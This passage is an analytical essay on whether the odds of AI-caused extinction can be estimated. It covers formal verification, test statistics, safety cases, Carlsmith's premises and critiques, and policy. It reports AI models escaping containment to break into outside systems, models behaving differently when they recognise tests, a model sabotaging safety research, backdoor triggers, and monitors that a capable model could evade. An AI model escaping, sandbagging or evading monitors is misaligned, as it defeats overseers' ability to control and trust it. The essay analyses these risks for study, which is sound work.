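Engineers routinely write specifications for lifts, drones and medical devices, but nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about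 what counts as harm.

An AI system could satisfy a rule that humanity must survive by keeping a few thousand people in captivity. So although extinction seems easier to specify, because almost everyone agrees on what it would be, the rule would also have to forbid permanent disempowerment, and nobody has a mathematical definition of meaningful influence over the future.

The verifier is the part with the best prospects, partly because it can work without anyone understanding the AI system. An AI system could propose a new controller for a power grid together with a proof that the controller never overloads a line. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would install the controller only if the proof was valid. This approach works less well for an agent that acts thousands of times a day in situations nobody foresaw, since each action would need its own proof. Hatfield-Dodds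 thinks that anyone who used verified tools instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors.

Tegmark is more hopeful. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool worked out the network's method and wrote it as an ordinary program, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers, including numbers the network had never seen. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The proof covers only the program, so people would have to use the program instead of the network. Nobody has turned a whole frontier model into a program that people can verify.

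Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes replacing the single world model with many. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network would estimate how probable each theory of the world is, given the data. Suppose a theory with a probability of 99% implies that an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and a theory with a probability of 1% implies a 10% chance. The average, weighted by probability, is about 0.1%. A more cautious system would use the highest figure from any theory that is still plausible, which is 10%, and would not take the action. More computing should make the network's estimates more accurate, but the highest figure is a valid upper limit on the risk only if at least one of the theories is close to the truth. Owain Evans knew of no theory that had predicted emergent misalignment, so a system of this kind might not have warned of it.

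Two and a half years after the proposal, no frontier model has come with such a guarantee. A guarantee for one company's model also wouldn't cover its competitors' models, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution isn't enough unless everyone adopts it.

### When proofs become cheap

Labour is becoming much less of an obstacle to writing proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude has 17 million lines, 85 times as many as seL4's. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics, much of it with proofs that a computer can check. If AI can do the same for software, a proof that took 20 person-years in 2009 might take a few days. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote it, because a small checking program would reject any invalid step. Companies could also verify a system again after every change.

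However, a proof only shows that the program meets the specification someone wrote. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice that omission, but omissions from a thousand-page definition of harm would be much harder to spot. Developers who rewarded AI systems for producing verified programs would also be rewarding them for finding such gaps. AI could help to write the definition, but people would still have to judge whether it captured what they meant. Mathematicians don't have this problem with the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated precisely in one sentence.

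Proofs that take little effort to produce could do the most good in the ordinary software around an AI model. "No data leaves this computer" is a much simpler specification than "nobody comes to harm", and companies badly need software that meets it. In July 2026 a research model at OpenAI got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. The model got out through a service that OpenAI's researchers used to download software. On 20 September another agent reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses.

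A verified kernel might not have stopped the second escape, because the fault was in how people had set up the network. A proof would have had to cover that configuration too. Proving that a container is secure is also of little use once the model is given access to systems outside it. When OpenAI moves a model from research to use by its own staff, the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

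### Three million trials

Most evidence about the safety of AI models comes from testing. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it will get through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

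A self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Such a record is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest when they write that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles.

The same rule makes extinction almost impossible to test for. Showing that a kind of AI has less than a 1% chance per year of causing extinction would take about 300 years of use without extinction. Even that record would be suspect, because people can only count the years they survived. Testers can look for smaller failures instead, such as attempts to escape, but they have to estimate how often an attempt would lead to disaster.

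The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and tests of AI may be neither. Suppose testers run three million trials, but these are variations on only 1,000 situations, and the model always behaves the same way within each one. Those count as only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper bound is 0.3%, not one in a million. Users also try things that testers didn't. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. A saboteur could also train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase might have no practical way of discovering this.

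Models often recognise tests, which is another reason to doubt that the trials are representative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests apparently made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot. Correct and incorrect information about the purpose had opposite effects.

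A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months.

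Here, the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour elsewhere differed between models, and it can change with a new version or one line of text. Testers therefore can't correct for it as they could if it were always the same size and in the same direction. Three million trials without misbehaviour would put an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in tests, but leave its behaviour elsewhere uncertain.

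### What companies offer instead

Without a proof or enough trials, AI companies are turning to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence that can include test results, proofs and expert judgement. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to do the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about how to apply safety cases to frontier AI as "nascent".

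OpenAI wants companies to be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

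In November, OpenAI explained its safeguards in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, the safeguards have four layers: training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

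The September escape tested these layers. Isolation failed, but the monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This improvement is useful evidence for a safety case, but the control only helps if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

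As with the safety arguments for colliders, extra layers help most if their flaws are unrelated. In that case, four layers that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together one time in 100 million. But a model capable enough to hide its intentions might defeat the alignment tests and the monitors in the same way. If such a common cause defeats all four layers one time in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, however good each layer looks on its own. A safety case therefore has to show that the layers are independent, and a mistake in that part of the argument could do the most damage.

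*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which people will use it. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Unlike a lift, which stays in its shaft, an AI agent that can write programs, rent computers and persuade people may be able to extend its own boundary. There is also no short list of conditions of use for a model that will attempt almost any task.

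Aviation and nuclear regulators can compare a safety case with a numerical target. US and European rules for airliners expect any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by testing, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a target of less than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Most of those reactors weren't subject to the American target, but at that rate fewer than two such accidents would be expected.

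The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because aviation regulators don't demand a failure probability for software. They know of no reliable way to calculate one, so they require stricter development and checking for software whose errors could do more harm. But flight software has a fixed job, and engineers know what each part of it is for.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Two members of the advisory group could accept every test result, estimate the remaining risk of catastrophe at 0.01% and 5% respectively, and still agree that OpenAI had sufficiently minimized it. If the framework set a limit of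 one in a million, they would have to compare their estimates with that number. They would then discover that they disagreed, and neither could approve the release because both estimates are above the limit.

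## Can the odds be worked out by argument?

People who disagree about the remaining risk could try to find the source of their disagreement by splitting the risk into smaller questions, estimating a probability for each and multiplying the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

### Six premises and their product

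Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from nearly all of humanity, with disastrous results for its future. People could still be alive, so this isn't an estimate of extinction. The systems he had in mind, labelled "powerful agents" in the table, would beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

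He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agents | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
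| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He had never claimed much precision. The lowest and highest figures he found reasonable gave products of about 1% and about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound for disasters of this kind, because one could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build a powerful agent out of curiosity, even without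 a strong incentive.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the list. Multiplying the first three figures gives a 42% chance that powerful agents will be possible, tempting to build and hard to make safe, compared with his 21%. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that catastrophe would follow if all three were true, while he gave 25%. They evidently expected people to stop the problem before it became catastrophic. Part of the gap comes from a difference in values, since the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe.

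The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. Good Judgment combined the group's answers to each question separately, so the combined answers need not be consistent with each other, as one person's should be. On a broader question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from artificial general intelligence that escapes human control, assuming that such intelligence exists by 2070. Carlsmith read their reasons and changed his mind only a little.

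Events since 2021 have mostly supported the premises about capability and incentives. Companies sell AI agents to millions of customers, and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Treating the first two premises as certain raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to about 10%, and the product of the superforecasters' figures from 0.2% to 0.3%. The two estimates could therefore still be more than 30 times apart after further progress in capability.

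The break-ins of 2026 are more relevant to their disagreement. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that lying, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources would be "warning shots". OpenAI's research model did at least two of these when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which turns Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, lists another early sign, that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use, and models now often recognise when they are being tested.

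All this makes safe agents look harder to build, but a warning can lead people to fix the problem. Carlsmith gave several reasons not to count on that. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody catches. More capable systems get caught less often, even if they behave no better. And a careless company may carry on after a careful one stops. He compared this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the danger in the 1980s, yet emissions kept rising. If reports of AI systems breaking out become rarer in 2027, that could mean developers have solved the problem or that the systems have learned to hide it.

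### Why the number of steps matters

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance at that point, while prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

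Silver multiplied correctly, but he should have put the candidate's chances at the last two stages well above 50%, because someone who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and critics suspect that Carlsmith made it too. People also dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product.

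Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can greatly understate the chance that they all fail. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those figures gives about a 6% chance that all four fail. But the first failure is a strong sign that the problem is hard, so the others will probably fail too. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 33%.

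Dropping the stages isn't a good solution either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that long election campaigns do wear down outsiders. A forecaster who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, who was briefly popular. Carlsmith similarly notes that short arguments can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That's a weak check because he already knew the answer he had reached with six, as he more or less admits.

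In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI (a "technical plateau"). Humanity might ban it (a "cultural plateau"). If it is built, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would lead them to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, where destruction means extinction, near-extinction or a complete loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years.

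They work out what several imaginary people would conclude. Each percentage is the chance that a safeguard works if every safeguard to its left has failed.

| Who | Technical plateau | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
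| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chance of survival, which the optimist puts only about three times as high as the pessimist does.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident because each way of surviving faces a serious problem. Huge amounts of money and talent are going into making AI more powerful. A ban would need the whole world to agree, even though every country would have a reason to cheat. AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to become ever more reliable as the systems improved. They therefore put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can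 get below 5% only by giving safe goals and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% if neither plateau happens, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

This method shifts the burden of proof, because a sceptic has to explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in an account of how it dies out. But its result depends on the number of steps just as much as Carlsmith's does. Cappelen and colleagues say there may be other ways to survive and leave readers to add them. Adding two more, each with a 50% chance of working, would cut the moderate optimist's figure from about 6% to 1.6%, below their minimum of 5%.

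The result changes even more if we treat survival as the outcome that requires every step to go right. Nate Soares argued for this approach in his review of Carlsmith's report. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three steps and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 77%.

| Number of steps, each with a 50% chance | P(doom) if every step must go wrong for disaster to happen | P(doom) if every step must go right for humanity to survive |
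|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Someone who answers "50%" whenever they have no idea can reach almost any p(doom), depending on who wrote the questions. A careful person would avoid this by adjusting their answers to suit the questions. To keep a p(doom) of 5% when the answers are multiplied together, they would have to average about 22% per question with two questions, 47% with four and 61% with six. But anyone who can do that already has a p(doom) and is using the questions only to check it.

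### An estimate of 1.6%

The estimate also depends on how people combine uncertain answers. In 2022 Bates, who has a background in health economics, searched two online forums for calculations of the risk and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that used different numbers. Bates then asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give their own figures for the steps, without the 2070 deadline. Their answers implied a risk of 10% or more, but Bates's best estimate was 1.6%.

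Bates treated each step as uncertain, repeatedly drew a value for every step from the range of answers, and multiplied each set of values together. Most of the products were small, because a single low value makes the product low, but a few were large. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives the small products much more influence than an ordinary average does.

In the table above, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 65.6% and the strong optimist's is 0.01%. The ordinary average of these chances is 33%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.4%. The odds are about 1.9 to 1 and 0.0001 to 1, and their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.014 to 1.

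If the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right, the chance of destruction is 33%, so the ordinary average is the right one for someone asking whether humanity will survive. Bates's other conclusion, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, could still be true. A person can think they probably live in a safe world and still have a high p(doom), because the risk in the dangerous worlds is high enough to raise the average.

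One detail from the survey agrees with the superforecasters' answers. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave roughly a three-in-four chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI system, while the others gave about even odds. This step accounted for nearly all the difference between the groups' overall estimates.

### Ice in hot water

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone needs to multiply the probabilities of separate premises to predict human extinction. In a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they compare AI with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. It's also safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, without knowing which numbers will come up. Yudkowsky and Soares call such predictions "easy calls"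 and count human extinction among them, but they consider the date of superintelligence, or the weapon it would use, a hard call.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out how they get there. The main steps are these:

1. Someone will build superintelligence unless governments prevent it, because the laws of physics allow it, companies expect to profit from it, and AI can speed up the research.
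2. Developers will grow it by adjusting billions of numbers, and won't be able to read in those numbers what it will do.
3. Training a system to succeed makes it act as though it wants things, just as a chess program acts as though it wants to win.
4. It will want something its developers didn't intend. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and the result was a species that craves ice cream.
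5. It will have a use for the Earth's resources and little use for people, and it will win any conflict with them.

They add that developers will have only one chance. Developers can test a system that is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to warning a friend who is about to drink poison, even though the friend could conceivably survive. Still, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

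An outcome is easy to predict when almost every possibility leads to it and nothing favours the exceptions. Ice melts in warm water because almost all the ways of sharing the heat among the molecules leave everything liquid. A lottery ticket almost certainly loses because very few combinations win and the draw is fair. Extinction would be easy to predict in this way only if nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have were deadly to people and training were bad at finding the others.

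Instrumental convergence gives some support to the first condition, since money, computers and energy are useful for almost any goal. The second is much less certain, because training is designed to find rare things. Almost every string of 100 letters is gibberish, yet language models write readable sentences. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training can't find safe goals in the same way. They can fairly reply that anyone can see whether a sentence is readable, while models with different motives may behave identically. This is a good reason to doubt that training will produce safe goals, but it doesn't show that they are as unlikely as a winning lottery ticket.

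Paul Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks people carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least up to roughly today's human level of ability. He also thinks the method might fail well beyond that level, so his argument gives only limited reassurance about superintelligence.

Emergent misalignment is probably the best recent evidence on whether developers get the goals they intend, and it supports both sides. Models turned malicious without anyone intending it, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but a small change to the training examples mostly prevented it. An outcome is easier to predict when it doesn't depend on small details, as when an ice cube melts in hot water whatever the shape of the glass. If a model's character depends on details as small as this, its final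 state looks harder to predict.

Chess may be a better analogy than ice. A beginner playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. In 1975 someone could also have predicted that future chess programs wouldn't give away their queens for nothing. These forecasts work because everybody knows a chess program's goal and the rules of the game. People would have to predict the winner of a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing its goals, or whether it had any reason to oppose them. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would choose to.

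People who can predict how something will end can usually predict some of what happens on the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where it will be next month. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems will do things their makers didn't intend, and many have. But someone who expects a manageable series of faults would have predicted the same thing. The two views differ most sharply over what happens once AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, and at that point it becomes impossible to check which view is right.

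Kraus thinks the case for expecting disaster depends on how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a hostile one would succeed, and what people do before it arrives. A person who was 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of these three questions, given pessimistic answers to the earlier ones, would be 73% sure of disaster. To be 99.5% sure, they would need to average 99.8% across the three. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that the questions aren't really separate, because an AI system far cleverer than people would defeat both their safeguards and their armies. Even then, they would have to be almost certain that developers can't reach such a system through a series of small steps, using each generation to help make the next one safe. Kraus sees no convincing reason to expect a sudden jump from systems weak enough to study safely to systems that could kill everyone.

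Events in the year since Kraus's review have tested his third question a little. The book includes a story about an AI system called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. Its makers do no serious safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Kraus found this hard to believe of a world with such advanced AI. When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, companies were testing and monitoring their models, and several polls had found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. People had clearly noticed the danger, but they hadn't stopped building stronger systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares could say that their story differed from reality only in detail. Sable also becomes a true superintelligence only later in the story, so humanity's survival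 so far doesn't refute them.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that competition leads to a similar end state. They expect AI to be able to do every valuable task better than people. A company that keeps slow human managers will then lose customers to one that doesn't, so whichever company moves first, people will hand over decisions without any AI system having to seize power. They also expect the change to be permanent, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

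There are already signs of such a handover at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. But people can delegate work and keep the power to take it back, as shareholders do when they hire a chief executive. Growiec and Prettner's argument would need two more premises to make extinction predictable: that people will lose that power, and that the systems in charge will have goals that kill them. Growiec and Prettner give reasons to fear both. One is that people don't know exactly what they value, so they will give AI a rough substitute as its goal, such as economic output, and there are many more wrong goals to choose than right ones.

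Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give an example of a prediction that seemed easy but would have been wrong. When an explosion destroyed an airliner at about 10,000 metres in 1972, anyone would have predicted that everybody on board would die, but Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, survived the fall.

### Superintelligent and submissive

Yann LeCun thinks anyone can rule out extinction, for several reasons that don't all depend on each other. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People seek power because evolution shaped them to survive and compete in groups, they said, and nobody has to build that drive into a machine. LeCun also thinks that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He expects the designers of human-level AI to write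 goals and limits into it, and to make it safe by gradual improvement, as engineers did with jet engines. According to Quirk, Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that AI can be "both superintelligent and submissive to humans".

LeCun's point about evolution counters the idea that machines will want power for its own sake, but not instrumental convergence, the idea that they will seek power as a means to other goals. Evolution didn't shape the Anthropic model that tried to sabotage safety research or the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Neither case shows a lasting ambition to rule, but both show that training can produce some of the behaviour he considers unlikely.

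LeCun could fairly reply that these were language models, which aren't the kind of AI he wants to build. But other companies are building them, so he could call the risk negligible on those grounds only if language models stopped improving before they became dangerous. Their progress in mathematics and programming has made that harder to believe. Skill in fields where a computer can check the answers might still not carry over to running a business or fighting a war, and METR's staff did find that models design poor tests of AI.

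Someone would have to show that the limits of the design he prefers still hold when a very capable system looks for ways around them. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to prove something similar, but nobody knows how to write the specification such a proof would need. Gradual improvement worked for jet engines because engineers could examine the wreckage after a crash and build a better engine. It would work for AI as long as humanity survives every serious failure.

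None of this shows that LeCun is wrong to think the risk is small. His reasons are roughly three of the survival stories: a technical plateau for language models, safe goals, and oversight that improves with practice. Anyone who gave each story a 90% chance of coming true, even if the others failed, would put the risk at 0.1%. If the chances were equal, each would have to be 99% to bring the risk down to one in a million.

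### What else would have to fail

Another argument for low odds of extinction accepts that AI may become powerful and hostile, but holds that several barriers would all have to fail before it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki list six: alignment, testing, containment, government, attempts to intervene, and people's ability to survive and recover. If each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of extinction would be one in a million.

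Sienicki and Sienicki don't do this calculation or give any probability of extinction. They warn that barriers can share weaknesses and that a disaster may skip some of them. For example, if a company voluntarily puts an AI system in charge of a power grid, the system doesn't have to break out of containment. They argue that evidence for one failure isn't evidence for the next. If a model escapes from a test environment, we learn that containment can fail, but much less about whether anyone could shut the model down afterwards.

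Carlsmith and Kraus describe many obstacles a hostile system would face after escaping. It would need computers to run on, and gaining new abilities might require slow experiments in the real world. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide. Companies could use cheap AI models to read everything a stronger one writes and look for signs of a plot, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. There might also be billions of other AI agents, some of which would side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents loyal, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead.

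Anyone who concludes from these obstacles that the risk is negligible would need to know how well they work against an opponent that is trying to get past them. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. There are a few early results from 2026. Containment failed twice at OpenAI, but in September monitoring caught the escape and people stopped the agent. The barriers after containment therefore helped, but against a system that was nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

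The last barrier, survival, separates extinction from a takeover. Scattered survivors of a plague or a nuclear war could start to rebuild because the cause of the disaster would have passed, but after a takeover the AI system would still be there. If it set out to kill people, or to cover the Earth with power plants and solar panels as Sable does, living on a remote island wouldn't save anyone for long. If it left such places alone, or had some reason to keep people alive, extinction could be much less likely than a takeover. No AI system has yet been in a position to make this choice, so the events of 2025 and 2026 don't help to decide between these possibilities.

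## Is a probability that no one can check of any use?

Neither calculation nor argument has produced odds of extinction that both sides accept, and some researchers think governments should stop using such odds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if academics forecast extinction or companies use the forecasts privately, but they object when a government relies on a forecast to restrict what people do. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the government owes those people a justification that they couldn't reasonably reject. A developer barred from releasing a model openly, for instance, can fairly ask for the basis of a forecast that puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

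### Three ways to justify a forecast

A forecaster could estimate the probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, and that this is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, but all of those had happened before. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

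Another way is to work from a theory. No astronomer has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but researchers have records of thousands of small ones and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to the large ones. They can also use physics to work out roughly how big an asteroid would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing it would take to match a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the result wouldn't show whether people would keep control of AI.

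The forecaster could also ask people to trust their judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who is good at calling elections hasn't shown any skill at predicting alien landings. They also argue that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, while G knows it too but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but if they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the higher score.

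That goes too far, because about 100,000 forecasts are enough if F and G forecast the same events, so that luck affects both equally. Checking one forecaster directly takes even fewer. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If none happens, the forecaster was probably overestimating, because accurate forecasts would have only a 5% chance of producing that result. But this would test the forecaster only on events that people survive and can count, so the objection about elections and aliens still holds.

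Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. They also blame the scoring, since one common rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. The worry about scoring seems misplaced, because a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% will get the best average score by saying about 5%, which is also the right figure for them to act on.

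### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

However, a government that adopts only measures worthwhile at zero risk will choose the same measures as one that is certain the risk is zero. A reader asked in a comment on the essay whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions would do harm in that case too, but that is also a prediction about advanced AI, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

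Any decision about costs implies something about the odds. US transport regulators count roughly $13 million for each death that a safety rule prevents. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. It is worth the money if

odds of extinction × 1/100 × $4,400 trillion > $10 billion,

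which is true at any odds above about 0.02%. An official who rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the odds are lower than that, or as if the measure would work less well than its supporters think. Nobody can tell which from the decision alone, but they could if the official had to write down both numbers.

The argument from liberal democracy also applies in both directions, because a government that lets companies continue AI research exposes its citizens to a danger that some of them could reasonably refuse to accept.

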